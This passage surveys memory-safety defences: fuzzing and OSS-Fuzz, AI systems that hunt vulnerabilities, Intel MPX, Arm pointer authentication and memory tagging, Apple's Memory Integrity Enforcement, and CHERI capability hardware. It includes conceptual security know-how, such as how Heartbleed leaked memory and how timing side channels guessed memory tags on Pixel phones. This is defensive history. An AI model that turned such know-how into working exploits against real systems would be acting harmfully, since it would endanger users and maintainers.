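Zalewski doubted that academic fuzzers built on constraint solvers could find new bugs in software that others had already fuzzed well. He pointed to two researchers whose blind fuzzing of FFmpeg, a widely used video library, had led to about a thousand fixes. SAGE's results in Windows suggest that he was too sceptical about solvers, but he understood what would get a tool adopted. Academics came to accept AFL too. By 2022, researchers in universities and companies had spent five years improving it, according to *Registered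 Report* (2022), a study of AFL's design. Volunteers have extended AFL in a version called AFL++.

The 1988 method still finds crashes that coverage-guided fuzzing misses. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, fuzzed ten Linux utilities with both the original tools and the coverage-guided fuzzer AFL++. They also fuzzed new versions that AI agents had written from the manuals. AFL++ found ten crashes and the original tools found seven, with none in common. Three of the seven were in a program that AFL++ could not test because the program needs a terminal.

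The AI-written versions had 5 distinct failures and the existing ones had 19. The agents had already checked their code with sanitizers and fixed what they found, which may explain part of the difference. One crash in the existing code came from treating characters as signed numbers, a mistake Miller's students had found decades earlier.

### Heartbleed and OSS-Fuzz

AFL was free, but someone still had to set it up, pay for the computers and deal with the results. Many libraries that much of the Internet relied on had only a few maintainers, some unpaid. In April 2014 one of these libraries, OpenSSL, turned out to contain the Heartbleed bug.

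OpenSSL let a client check that a connection was still alive by sending a short message, which the server would send back. The client also stated the message's length, and OpenSSL didn't check that it was correct. If a client sent one byte but claimed to have sent 65,535, the server replied with that byte and nearly 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to it in memory, which could include passwords and secret keys. Miller and colleagues class this bug, Heartbleed, with the overflow that the Morris worm used, since both access memory outside a buffer.

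Reading past the end of a buffer usually doesn't crash a program, so a fuzzer on its own would probably have missed Heartbleed. AddressSanitizer makes the program crash when this happens. In 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck ran AFL, a fuzzer, with AddressSanitizer on a vulnerable version of OpenSSL and found the error within hours. Both tools had been available before Heartbleed was disclosed.

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016 and has described it as a response to Heartbleed. A project's maintainers write build instructions and a short function that passes the fuzzer's bytes to their library. Google then fuzzes the library continuously on its own machines, with sanitizers enabled. It reports each crash privately, along with the input that caused it, and later reruns that input to confirm the fix. Google has also paid rewards for adding projects. In May 2025 it reported that more than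 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs had been found and fixed across 1,000 projects.

Google pays for the computers, but maintainers still have to find time for setup and repairs. That may be why most projects aren't on OSS-Fuzz. *Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,245 widely used C and C++ repositories and found 311 of them (7.3%) on OSS-Fuzz, along with six of 1,278 other packaged projects. Some of the rest may run their own fuzzers.

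### Why developers accepted it

Fuzzing, like static analysis, adds no overhead to the released program. It also produces crashing inputs, which settle most arguments about whether a report is right. Customers could insist that Coverity's static analyzer was wrong, but a developer who receives a crashing input can run it and watch the program fail. The reports still need some sorting because many inputs may trigger the same bug, and Shafique and colleagues had to replay AFL++'s reports because some failures depended on timing.

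Fuzzing already produced reliable bug reports with little effort in 1990, when Miller's team offered Unix vendors its tools, test inputs and some fixes. Five years later, many of the bugs remained. At the time, a crash in an obscure utility was only a nuisance. By 2016, developers knew that attackers could use such crashes to break into systems, and Google was willing to pay for the testing. The reliable reports and low effort made fuzzing easy to accept, but they probably weren't enough to make it routine.

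### AI systems that look for vulnerabilities

A language model can analyze code for possible errors and try to construct the inputs that trigger them, including rare inputs that a fuzzer may never produce. In November 2024 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database, by looking for variants of bugs that developers had already fixed. Google's researchers then fuzzed SQLite for 150 hours of processor time without finding the error.

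The US research agency DARPA ran a two-year contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities on their own. Most finalists combined language models with fuzzing and static analysis. In the August 2025 final, their systems found 54 vulnerabilities the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real vulnerabilities.

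In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and gave selected partners access to the model. In November, OpenAI reported that one run of a model specialized in security had found 948 errors in the Linux kernel that would let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. OpenAI said the model also confirmed the errors and wrote patches for them. According to De Wachter and colleagues, OpenAI said the run cost at most $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per vulnerability.

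De Wachter's team, which works at a security company, tried a much smaller model. Simple programs first searched more than 4,000 projects for suspicious code, such as a function that lacks a check developers had added to a similar function elsewhere. A model small enough for a gaming PC then ranked the candidates, and stronger models and people investigated the highest-ranked ones. The team confirmed 187 memory errors. Each one crashed a test program under AddressSanitizer, though this doesn't prove that an attacker could reach the error in the real software. The paper doesn't name the affected projects because the repairs are still pending, so outsiders cannot yet check the results.

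The small model contributed less than the total suggests. It scored a vulnerable function higher than an unrelated harmless one 73% of the time. This fell to 56%, barely better than chance, when the harmless function was the repaired version of the vulnerable one. In a test on 75 known vulnerabilities, the whole system put 16 among a project's top 25 candidates, while random ordering of the same candidates would have put about 11 there. The simple searches had missed most of the other 59 vulnerabilities, so the model never scored them.

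The search itself ran on three desktop machines listed at $4,000 to $7,000 each, but the team did not record what the stronger models and human reviewers cost. The search found no errors in the mature, heavily fuzzed libraries it covered, which is modest evidence that years of fuzzing had removed the errors that were easier to find.

### The load on maintainers

Someone still has to read every report, and a language model can describe a convincing vulnerability that doesn't exist. In an experiment that De Wachter and colleagues cite, one frontier model found an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel but produced about 50 false signals for each real one. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl, ended its payments for vulnerability reports in January 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written submissions. He has also credited AI analyzers with many real fixes. The people using these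 analyzers checked the results before sending them, which many reward seekers apparently didn't do.

Correct reports can be a burden too. In late 2025, FFmpeg's volunteers complained that Google was reporting bugs found by AI without providing patches or money to fix them. One bug was in a decoder for video from a 1990s computer game. OpenAI's model wrote patches for the kernel, which should help, but kernel developers have to review each patch before they can trust it. If finding a bug costs about $1,280 or less, a company can easily produce more reports than a small project can handle, and OSS-Fuzz's free computers don't speed up repairs.

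## Pointer checks built into processors, 2013–2026

Fuzzers and AI models find errors one at a time, and somebody has to fix each one. A bounds checker also stops errors nobody has found yet, but in software it slows most programs too much. Processor designers tried to reduce the slowdown by moving part of the checking into hardware. Intel announced its Memory Protection Extensions (MPX) in 2013 and had dropped them by the end of the decade. Arm's pointer authentication and memory tagging offer weaker guarantees, but the iPhone has adopted both.

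### Intel MPX

MPX works much like SoftBound, the compiler that keeps each pointer's bounds in a separate table. Suppose an array of ten 8-byte pointers occupies addresses 1000 to 1079. The compiler adds an instruction that puts the first and last address into one of four new registers. Before each access, two more instructions compare the address with these bounds, and the processor raises an exception if the address is outside them.

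Most programs use more than four pointers, so MPX has to keep the remaining bounds in memory, in a table with a 32-byte entry for each 8-byte pointer. The processor selects the entry using 17 bits of the address where the pointer is stored, so a full table takes 2¹⁷ × 32 bytes, or 4 megabytes, for every megabyte of the program's data.

Intel designed MPX for compatibility. Older processors ignore the MPX instructions, so a vendor can ship the same program to everyone. Each table entry also holds a copy of the pointer. If an unprotected library changes the pointer, the copy no longer matches, and the processor skips the check instead of applying outdated bounds. This prevents the false alarms that SoftBound could raise, but it leaves some pointers unchecked. The video encoder x264 got all its dynamic memory through a function that MPX didn't cover, so MPX had no bounds to check its pointers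 against.

Intel began selling processors with MPX in late 2015. Oleksenko, Kuvaiskii and colleagues (2017), in *Intel MPX Explained*, tested it on 38 benchmark programs with GCC and with Intel's own compiler:

| Checker | Average slowdown | Memory use | Programs that ran correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPX with GCC | About 150% | 1.9 times | 33 of 38 |
| MPX with Intel's compiler | About 50% | 2.1 times | 30 of 38 |
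| AddressSanitizer | 55% | 2.8 times | 38 of 38 |

AddressSanitizer, which needs no special hardware, was about as fast as the better version of MPX. SoftBound, a research prototype, ran only the simpler programs. Checking only writes reduced the slowdown of MPX to between 18% and 30%, but an attacker can still use an unchecked read to redirect a write.

Comparing a pointer with a bound took one processor cycle, but only one execution unit could calculate the addresses for these checks, so they had to queue. Loading bounds from a table or storing them there took four to six cycles and required two memory reads. Oleksenko and colleagues speculated that more execution units could bring the slowdown below 20%, but Intel never built such a processor.

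MPX's overhead on servers varied widely. Apache kept about 95% of its throughput because the network was the bottleneck, but its memory use rose from 9.4 to 120 megabytes. Apache allocates about a megabyte of pointer-heavy data for each client, the worst case for MPX's bounds tables. Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory, lost half its throughput with MPX and almost none with AddressSanitizer.

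### Threads and one-element arrays

MPX reads a pointer and its bounds with separate instructions, and another thread can interfere between them:

1. Thread 1 reads a pointer to object A.
2. Thread 2 replaces it with a pointer to object B and stores B's bounds.
3. Thread 1 reads the bounds and gets those of B.

If thread 1 now uses A correctly, the check fails and the program crashes. If an error makes thread 1 overrun A into B, the check passes. Oleksenko and colleagues produced both results with a small test program, although none of their multithreaded benchmarks ran into the problem. A lock around each pair of instructions would fix it, but they expected the locks to slow programs considerably.

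MPX can also catch an overflow from one field of a record into the next, which object-based checkers miss. The compiler does this by narrowing the bounds to the field that the program is using. But C programmers often end a record with an array declared as `name[1]` and then allocate room for many more elements. MPX enforces the declared size, so it stops the program at the second element. The web server Nginx had such an array, and the researchers had to change its declaration to `name[0]`. Seven of the 38 benchmark programs had similar arrays. A few others rearranged pointers in ways that MPX could not support without substantial changes.

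Programs that ran correctly with MPX were not always safe. With GCC's default settings, 41 of 64 test attacks succeeded, partly because a faulty library function erased the bounds. Two changes to the settings stopped all 64. MPX also missed a known Nginx overflow that AddressSanitizer caught, because the overflow happened inside a C library function that had no checked version. MPX did not protect against use after free.

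### How MPX disappeared

Oleksenko and colleagues expected Intel to fix most of these problems in later versions. But in May 2017, the GCC developer Biener proposed a public note that MPX was being deprecated (*Deprecate MPX for GCC 7*, 2017). Another developer answered that people at Intel were still fixing it. Biener replied that he didn't see anybody using the feature, that GCC could not compile itself with MPX switched on, and that maintaining the code was a lot of work.

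A year later, Linux kernel developer Gleixner (2018), in *x86*, asked what use MPX was if no generally available compiler supported it. GCC 9.1 dropped MPX in 2019, and Intel listed it as removed from its processors starting that year. Linux removed its last MPX code in version 5.6, in 2020. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'mpx-for-linus'* explains that applications had to be recompiled to use MPX, that this was possible only for a short time, and that Linux was the only mainstream system ever to support it widely. Schimpe (2024), in *gdb*, proposed retiring the MPX commands in a widely used debugger five years after the hardware had gone.

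Phoronix, a Linux news site, noted in *Gutting Out Intel MPX Support To Be Finished Up* that developers had turned to AddressSanitizer and similar tools instead of MPX. For testing, MPX added too little to what AddressSanitizer already did. In production, it was too slow for many programs, and customers would have encountered its false alarms.

### Pointer authentication

Arm's pointer authentication checks whether someone has tampered with a pointer, but does not check bounds. When a program saves a return address, the processor computes a short cryptographic code from the address, its position on the stack and a secret key. It stores the code in the bits of the 64-bit pointer that the address does not need. Before the function returns, the processor computes the code again. If the two codes differ, the program crashes instead of jumping to the attacker's address.

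If the code fills 15 unused bits, a forged pointer has a 1 in 32,768 chance of carrying the right one. An attacker who reads one code from memory can't compute the code for another address, because the key stays in the processor. This is an advantage over XOR canaries, where one leaked secret is enough to forge any return address. But the attacker may be able to reuse a complete signed pointer somewhere that expects the same key and context. The program also remains vulnerable to attacks that change only data.

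Return addresses are easy to protect because the same function signs and checks each one, which rarely affects other code. But a function pointer may come from one library and be used by another. If the first library doesn't sign it, the check in the second will crash a correct program. Everyone who compiles the two libraries therefore has to agree on which pointers to sign and how.

Apple could deploy pointer authentication by itself because it designs the iPhone's chips, maintains the compiler and builds the operating system. It introduced the feature with the A12 chip in 2018 and was the first company to deploy it, according to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*. Other systems had to wait for separate companies and projects to add support. In 2019 the GCC compiler offered a single option for both signing return addresses and branch target identification, but each program's developers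 or distributor still had to turn it on.

Pointer authentication made the processor do extra work for every pointer it signed or checked, and Apple had to compile its system libraries to follow the same rules. The first version also introduced a weakness, because the processor could check a code while running instructions ahead of time, and the timing depended on whether the code was right. Apple acknowledges that an attacker could use this to find a valid code without causing a crash. It still credits pointer authentication with making exploits considerably harder to write. It started designing a broader defense soon afterwards.

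### How memory tagging works

Arm announced its Memory Tagging Extension in 2018. The processor gives every 16-byte block of memory a 4-bit tag, a number from 0 to 15, and each pointer carries a tag in its unused bits. Whenever the program uses a pointer, the processor compares the pointer's tag with the memory's tag.

Suppose a program allocates 40 bytes. The memory allocator reserves three blocks, or 48 bytes, and tags both the blocks and the pointer with 9. If the next object has the tag 4, a write to byte 49 fails because the tags don't match. A write to bytes 41 to 48 isn't detected, but it reaches only padding. When the program frees the object, the allocator changes the tag of its blocks to, say, 2. An old pointer still has the tag 9, so the processor also catches a use after free.

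An allocator can give neighbouring objects different tags, so that an ordinary overflow into the next object always fails. An attacker who reaches a more distant object, or memory that has received a new random tag, has a 1/16 (6.25%) chance that the tags match. If the attack needs two such matches, the chance is 1/256. An attacker who can keep trying against fresh random tags has about a 51% chance of getting a match within 11 attempts (1 − (15/16)¹¹). But every wrong guess crashes the program and can leave a record.

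These odds are poor compared with the complete checks of MPX, but tagging is much easier to fit into existing software. The tag is part of the pointer, so a program reads both at once, with no gap in which another thread could change one of them. Ordinary instructions carry out the check, so old compiled code can benefit as soon as the system's allocator assigns tags. The tags take 4 bits for every 128 bits of memory, or about 3%. Some programs still need changes, because they store their own data in a pointer's unused bits or compare pointers in ways that tags break. An Apple training video for developers covers both cases.

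Tagging doesn't detect an overflow from one field to another inside the same object. It also isn't certain to catch an access far outside the object. Guaranteeing that would require pointers that carry their own bounds, as in the CHERI processor design.

### Guessing a tag without a crash

Arm's *5 Key Benefits of Memory Tagging Extension* (2023) promotes tagging both before and after software is released. Finding ordinary bugs is less demanding than stopping attacks, because the developer needs only one report. If a faulty access happens on 1,000 phones with random tags, about 940 of them will detect it.

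An attacker can try to learn the tag first. As with Spectre, the processor may perform a memory access early and then discard the result. A wrong tag causes no crash at this stage, but if it changes the timing, the attacker can try all 16 values and then use the right one in the real attack. Researchers did this on Google's Pixel phones and got past tagging in Chrome and the Linux kernel. This attack removes much of the protection against an attacker who can already run code on the phone, such as a script on a web page. It matters less when the attacker can only send data to the phone.

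Arm also lets the system choose whether the processor stops as soon as it detects a mismatch or continues and reports it a little later. Reporting later demands less of the hardware but gives an attacker time to act.

Google offered tagging on Pixel phones only as an opt-in feature. According to Apple, Google introduced it in 2024 as part of a program for users at particular risk. The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple's new memory protection?* (2025) points out that GrapheneOS was also using its own version on Pixels before Apple released its version.

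### Apple's answer to spyware

Apple introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement in September 2025 on all iPhone 17 models and the iPhone Air. Apple says the only attacks on the iPhone's operating system that it sees in practice come from mercenary spyware, which companies sell to governments and can spend millions of dollars developing. Consumer Reports' *Apple’s New iPhone Memory Protections Safeguard Devices Against Sophisticated Attacks* cites Pegasus as an example, which used a chain of three memory-safety errors called Trident.

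Apple had judged Arm's original design too weak for this purpose and worked with Arm on an improved specification, published in 2022. The original version didn't check accesses to untagged memory, such as global variables. The new one detects when a tagged pointer is used to access untagged memory. Apple also rejected delayed reporting of failed checks, and designed its chips so that tags can't affect speculative execution, the work a processor does before it is known to be needed.

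Tag checks take time, so Apple uses them only where faster methods fail. Its memory allocators, introduced in earlier versions of iOS, group objects by type and keep each group on separate pages. An attacker who reuses a freed object's memory will usually find another object of the same type there, which is less useful for an attack. Apple uses tags to separate the small objects within each group.

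This protection is always on for the kernel and more than 70 other system processes. Other companies have to enable it in their apps, including the messaging and social media apps that Apple considers likely entry points for attackers. Apple reports a "minimal performance impact" without giving a percentage, but says it devoted more chip area, processor speed and memory to security than ever before.

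To test the system, Apple's attack researchers tried to rebuild exploit chains that spyware had used against iPhones. None of the rebuilt chains worked, even after the researchers replaced the blocked errors with others. A chart of six of these chains shows each one failing at several steps. The researchers also tried newer errors that they thought most likely to work. These tests are better evidence than results from standard test programs, because the attackers adapted to the defense. But the attackers worked for the company that built it, and spyware firms may think of methods they did not.

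Outside commentators generally welcomed the design. The Eclectic Light Company expected it to make attacks significantly harder but noted that it doesn't protect against everything. Schneier on Security's *Apple's New Memory Integrity Enforcement* (2025) connected it with spyware such as Pegasus. These are opinions, not independent attempts to break the design.

Spyware differed from the Windows worms as a trigger because no single attack determined when Apple acted. Apple had begun this work soon after 2018, and its attack researchers joined in 2020. A new chip takes years to design, so Apple could not have responded to one incident within months. Tagging is also well suited to defending against spyware companies. A company whose attacks fail 15 times out of 16 risks exposing an exploit worth millions, while a criminal with a cheap attack can try the next phone.

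Apple's security guide now lists the M5, a chip used in Macs, together with the iPhone 17's A19, so the protection has spread beyond phones.

### Tagging on Intel and AMD processors

Intel and AMD announced in 2025 that they would define a common form of memory tagging, called ChkTag, for the x86 processors in most PCs and servers. They are working through a group they founded in October 2024 to keep their processors compatible (AMD, 2025), whereas Intel developed MPX alone.

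Evangelista writes in *ChkTag*, on Intel's website, that the new instructions will detect overflows and uses after free in applications, operating systems and firmware. Developers will be able to choose which individual memory accesses to check. Evangelista argues that software checkers are too slow for production. He or she names no processor that will include ChkTag and gives no release date. HWCooling's *Intel and AMD agree on future of x86 CPUs* reported that the specification would appear before the end of 2025.

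Developers have to change their programs before ChkTag can protect them. ChkTag therefore depends on outside compilers and operating systems, as MPX and Intel's shadow stack did, although the two chipmakers' agreement gives software developers a larger market.

Meanwhile, Linux developers are using tags on x86 for testing. *kasan* (2026), a patch series from March, adds a tag-based mode to the kernel's memory checker. The mode uses a newer processor feature that ignores some of a pointer's upper bits, so the kernel can store a tag there. It needs half as much memory as the existing x86 checker.

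## Capability hardware, 1970–2026

Memory tagging can miss an access far outside an object. A capability prevents such errors because it is a pointer that a program can't forge and that allows access only within its object's bounds and only for permitted operations, such as reading or writing. Plessey, a British electronics company, began building a computer around capabilities in about 1970, and Intel followed with a microprocessor. Both machines kept the bounds in tables that the processor had to consult. CHERI, the current design, is much faster because it stores the bounds in the pointer, but it still requires new chips and recompiled software.

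### One memory access on the Plessey System 250

Plessey designed the System 250 to control telephone exchanges and to run for an average of 50 years between failures. Maurice Wilkes, a computer scientist at Cambridge, had learned about capabilities on visits to the University of Chicago. He described them in a book on timesharing and sent a draft to Plessey's Jack Cotton, who added them to the design. According to *The Plessey System 250*, a book chapter on the machine, it was the first working computer with capability hardware and the first sold commercially. Plessey wanted capabilities mainly to contain faults, since a broken processor or program could damage only the memory for which it held capabilities.

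Suppose a 100-word block of memory starts at address 5000, and entry 37 of a central table describes it. A program that wants the word at position 20 goes through these steps:

1. The program asks the processor to load its capability for the block. In memory, this capability is a 24-bit word that contains the permissions and the number 37, but no address.
2. The processor looks up entry 37, which is three words long and gives the block's start (5000), its length (100) and a checksum.
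3. The processor puts the start, length and permissions into one of eight capability registers. It also saves the number 37 in memory, so that it can store the capability again later.
4. The processor adds 20 to 5000, checks that the result is inside the block and that the permissions allow reading, and reads address 5020.

An ordinary computer would need only the final read. Further accesses to the same block can skip the first three steps, but a program that keeps switching between objects has to repeat them each time.

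The table let the operating system move a block by updating its table entry and any registers that referred to the block, without searching memory for pointers to it. The System 250 prevented forgery by keeping capabilities and ordinary data in separate blocks, so a program could not write a number and then use it as a capability. This separation would be awkward for C programs, whose records often mix pointers and numbers.

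Cambridge built its own capability machine, CAP, which was running by 1976 and remained a research machine. *The Cambridge CAP Computer* explains that programs on the System 250 had to load capabilities explicitly, while CAP's microcode (a layer of instructions inside the processor) loaded them automatically into a unit with room for 64. CAP had its own compilers, file system and operating system, which Wilkes and Needham (1979) describe in *The Cambridge CAP computer and its operating system*.

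### Why Intel's iAPX 432 was slow

Intel's *Introduction to the iAPX 432 Architecture* (1981) promoted the company's new processor as "a dramatic advance in computer architecture". The 432 treated everything as a protected object, including running programs and the processors themselves, and checked every memory access against the object's bounds. Early tests took 10 to 20 times as long on the 432 as on the VAX-11/780, a popular minicomputer.

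Colwell, Hitchcock and colleagues (1985), in *Instruction Sets and Beyond*, used Intel's own simulator and found several reasons the Intel 432 was slow besides its protection, which many people had blamed. The compiler did almost no optimization and often repeated expensive calculations. The chip had no data cache and no registers for local data, and it sent both data and addresses over the same 16 pins. As a result, it spent 25–40% of its time waiting for memory. The protection also slowed the chip, since every function call set up a new protected environment whether or not the program needed one. One benchmark would have run 20% faster if it had used ordinary calls where they were sufficient.

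*Performance Effects of Architectural Complexity in the Intel 432* (Colwell, Gehringer and Jensen, 1988) later estimated the effects separately. According to Smotherman's summary in *Intel 432 (1975-1985)*, the compiler reduced the machine's throughput by 25–35% and poor instruction design reduced it by another 5–10%. Even with these and other faults corrected, the 432's form of object orientation would have made it two to three times slower.

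Table lookups seem to have slowed the 432 less than one might expect. It kept only four recent results, and finding any other address could take seven lookups in a row, but Colwell wrote in 1995 that he had never seen this cripple performance in his simulations. He thought the 432 was slow because it "got some basic things wrong". He also thought that its failure, after Intel had spent hundreds of millions of dollars, obscured a promising idea.

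Cantrill (2008), in *Revisiting the Intel 432*, concluded instead from the same analysis that the "basic things" went wrong because of the protection. The object hardware took up so much of the chip that Intel left out caches and registers, and the design relied on a clever compiler that nobody had written. Colwell's simulations could measure the effect of a missing cache but not why Intel had left it out, so they don't settle whether the protection was to blame.

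The two- to threefold slowdown in Colwell's figures is an overhead of 100–200%, far above the 10% or so that production software tolerates. But the 432 treated much more than memory as objects, so capabilities alone would probably have slowed it less. According to Hackaday's *Just How Bad Was The Intel IAPX432?* (2026), a hobbyist has since built a computer around the chip, and his benchmark suggests that its bad reputation wasn't entirely deserved.

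### CHERI puts the bounds in the pointer

The University of Cambridge and SRI International, an American research institute, have been developing CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) since 2010, at first with money from DARPA. *The Arm Morello Evaluation Platform*, by Grisenthwaite, Barnes and colleagues, explains how it works on a 64-bit Arm processor. Each pointer grows from 64 to 128 bits. Half holds the address, and the other half holds the permissions and compressed bounds.

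Suppose the 16-byte buffer that Aleph One overflowed starts at address 1000 on a CHERI machine, and the whole program has been recompiled:

1. The function creates a pointer to the buffer and limits its bounds to addresses 1000 to 1015.
2. It passes the pointer to strcpy. The bounds go with it, because they are part of the pointer.
3. For each of the first 16 bytes, the processor finds that the address is within bounds and writes the byte. It needs no table and makes this check at the same time as its usual check of the page's permissions.
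4. For byte 17, the address is 1016. The processor raises an exception, and the byte never reaches memory.

The saved frame pointer and the return address remain intact. As with fat pointers, a loop that moves a pointer just past the end of an array causes no false alarm.

To stop an attacker from writing a pointer with wider bounds, CHERI hardware keeps one extra bit, the tag, for every 128 bits of memory. Programs can't set the tag directly. If a program overwrites a capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag and no longer accepts the contents as a pointer. Programs can narrow a capability's bounds but not widen them. The tag is unrelated to the 4-bit numbers used in memory tagging, and the protection doesn't depend on a secret that an attacker could guess. IBM's System/38 had already used tagged capabilities in 1978.

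Teams at Cambridge and Edinburgh translated Arm's 62,000-line specification into mathematics and proved that, during normal execution, no program can increase the set of capabilities available to it. They found three security problems before Arm manufactured the chip.

The bounds and tag alone don't stop a use after free, because an old pointer still looks valid after the program frees the object. But tags let the system find every pointer in memory, so it can wait to reuse freed memory until it has found the capabilities that still point there and cleared their tags. The CHERI community calls this revocation. Microsoft's security researchers estimated that CHERI with revocation and cleared memory would have stopped at least two thirds of the critical vulnerabilities that Microsoft patched in 2019.

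CHERI's wider pointers have the same problem with old libraries that fat pointers had. Old programs can still run on a CHERI processor, but their 64-bit pointers carry no bounds. The operating system can at least confine such a program to one region of memory.

CHERI can also divide a program into compartments. Grisenthwaite and colleagues report that prototypes switched between compartments orders of magnitude faster than an operating system switches between processes. They leave open whether compartments would benefit large commercial programs enough to justify new hardware. Developers would still have to decide where to divide each program, which was also the difficult part of privilege separation.

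### Morello

In 2019, the UK government announced Digital Security by Design, a program to bring CHERI to industry. It was worth £187 million, including more than £50 million from Arm, according to the University of Cambridge. Its main product was Morello, a computer board with four CHERI processor cores running at 2.5 GHz. Morello came out in early 2022, and by 2023 Arm had delivered around 450 boards to about 50 institutions.

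Arm had 12 months for the project, so it added CHERI to an existing core, the Neoverse N1. Because Arm left the connections to memory at their old width, moving a 128-bit pointer took several cycles. The branch predictor, which guesses where the program will jump next, could not predict a jump's new bounds, so the processor sometimes had to wait for them.

Watson, Clarke and colleagues (2023), in *Early performance results from the prototype Morello microarchitecture*, estimated how much these compromises mattered. They reproduced Morello on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured, and ran a set of processor-heavy benchmarks on modified versions of the design:

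| Version | Average overhead |
|---|---|
| Morello as built | 15.17% |
| With one slow check removed | 7.72% |
| With a longer queue for memory writes as well | 6.28% |
| Estimate for a future optimized design | 2.2–3.2% |

By these figures, about four fifths of the overhead came from retrofitting an old core and from immature compilers. The rest came mainly from larger pointers, which are inherent to CHERI. A well-built CHERI processor would therefore be comfortably below the 10% limit, although Morello was above it.

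However, the team includes CHERI's designers and Arm's engineers. The last row is an estimate for a processor nobody has built, which the team got by running ordinary code with its pointers padded to 128 bits. Even the first row makes Morello look slightly better than it is, because the programs used a workaround for the branch predictor that reduced their protection.

An average can also hide large differences between programs. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) points out that doubling the size of pointers halves the number that fit in the processor's cache. A program that mostly follows pointers will therefore slow down much more than one that copies large blocks of data.

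### How much code has to change

CHERI's designers wanted existing C and C++ programs to need few changes. One engineer ported a complete desktop environment in three months, changing less than 0.03% of its 6 million lines. Watson and colleagues estimated that more than 70 organizations had adapted over 100 million lines of open-source code by 2023. These are the developers' own figures, but outside teams had similar experiences. One changed or added 49 lines to port a library of 216,650 lines, or about 0.02%.

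That team took part in a study by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). Faily (2025), in *Biting the CHERI bullet*, analyzed reports from 15 teams that spent up to 12 months porting defense-related software to Morello, including a smart camera, drone flight controls and a Python interpreter. Only one team had extensive experience with CHERI. Faily identified six kinds of blocker:

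- **Dependencies.** One team could not install a Python package because nobody had ported two widely used mathematics libraries to CheriBSD, the version of FreeBSD that most teams used.
- **Scarce knowledge.** The instructions were often out of date and scattered across several websites, with few realistic examples.
- **Missing utilities.** The debugger could not match a crash inside a compartment to the source code, so one team had to insert print statements to find errors.
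- **Performance.** A popular framework for communication between programs at times lost 35% of its throughput.
- **Instability.** Some boards reset themselves, and faulty drivers crashed the operating system.
- **Technical debt.** One build tool used pointer size to determine whether it was running on a 32-bit or 64-bit machine, and 128-bit pointers confused it.

The three enablers were tools that found memory errors unusually well, better code after the port, and the small number of changes. One team thought testing on Morello would be worthwhile even for software meant for ordinary processors, with CHERI serving the same purpose as AddressSanitizer.

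Faily warned that line counts understate the work, because finding the few lines that needed changing could take a long time. The Dstl study supports this, since teams that changed very little code still made slow progress and often had to reduce the scope of their projects. It provides less evidence about how well CHERI stops attacks, because the teams mostly tested whether their software still worked and only occasionally tested out-of-bounds access.

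### The reply from the CHERI Alliance

The CHERI Alliance, an industry body that promotes the technology, published a reply to Faily by Lindsay and Shaw, *Recent advances in CHERI enhancing stability, maturity, and accessibility*. Lindsay and Shaw both work for Codasip, which sells CHERI processor designs. They agreed that documentation and training needed work, but blamed most of the instability on Morello being a first research prototype with constantly changing software. They argued that newer hardware was better and that recent benchmarks had an average overhead of 3.8%.

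They did not say which benchmarks these were. The results Shaw presented in *CHERI performance* (2026) came from Codasip's X730 processor running on an FPGA, and he cautioned that other users' results might differ. The 3.8% is close to the estimate by Watson and colleagues, but it is a vendor's figure.

Lindsay and Shaw also replied to Faily's claim that CHERI by default prevents only two of the ten most important classes of software weakness. They accepted the count but pointed out that those two are among the weaknesses attackers exploit most. Faily had considered use-after-free a possible third, though he expected preventing it to break compatibility. According to the reply, CheriBSD now prevents it in ordinary programs.

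The reply is convincing about the hardware, which had known design compromises to fix. But even with a better processor, someone still has to port missing libraries and persuade outside projects to support CHERI. One of Faily's teams tried to port an open-source program whose developers were busy with their own overhaul and not particularly interested in CHERI.

### Who goes first

*CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), a study for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, described a deadlock in which chipmakers won't build hardware that has no software and developers won't write software for hardware that doesn't exist. Most customers don't know about the risk, so they don't ask for safer chips. The study concluded that many of the important barriers were economic rather than technical.

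The government tried to break this deadlock by paying for both the boards and the first software. DSIT estimated that the program had brought together 136 companies and about 875 people, mostly in Britain. Most of these people were engineers and security specialists, while senior managers in large companies knew less about CHERI.

CHERI was unlikely to appear in phones soon. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Arm all knew about it, but a great deal of software would need updating, and CHERI would take chip space from features that customers want more. On Morello, it made the processor cores and their caches up to 6% larger. Telecoms and car companies had more to gain, but they replace their equipment slowly and have complicated supply chains.

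DSIT's study expected capability hardware to appear first in small embedded chips, such as those in industrial controllers and connected household devices. These chips are simpler and cheaper to design, and developers can start from open-source designs. A new device may have little old software to port, and its manufacturer often chooses both the chip and the code. For equipment that stays in use for many years, the savings from avoiding patches could also cover the extra cost. This would be a welcome reversal, since embedded devices have been slow to adopt even canaries and ASLR.

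Microsoft Research designed CHERIoT for this market, using a small processor core based on RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may implement. The design included protection against use after free and support for compartments from the start. The nonprofit company lowRISC built a development board, Sonata, around a CHERIoT microcontroller. Lindsay and Shaw wrote that later participants in the UK program had a very positive experience with Sonata and its operating system.

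By 2024 Codasip had announced what DSIT's study called the first commercial CHERI-enabled chip, while most other implementations had not reached the market. RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V instruction set, has since been working on a standard version of CHERI that would let several companies build compatible processors. A shared standard could avoid the problem Intel had with MPX, which no other chipmaker supported. Finney (2026), announcing the CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026*, wrote that organizations were increasingly interested in CHERI, but that there was a need to establish what wider adoption would require. In November 2026, *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) still referred to industry prototypes and named Morello and CHERIoT as the two most prominent implementations.

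Arm said in 2023 that it expected to include a form of CHERI in future versions of its architecture if the Morello trials produced compelling arguments for it. Arm does not appear to have announced a successor to Morello. The October 2026 database study, which examined whether production systems should use such hardware, still had to run its CHERI tests on Morello.

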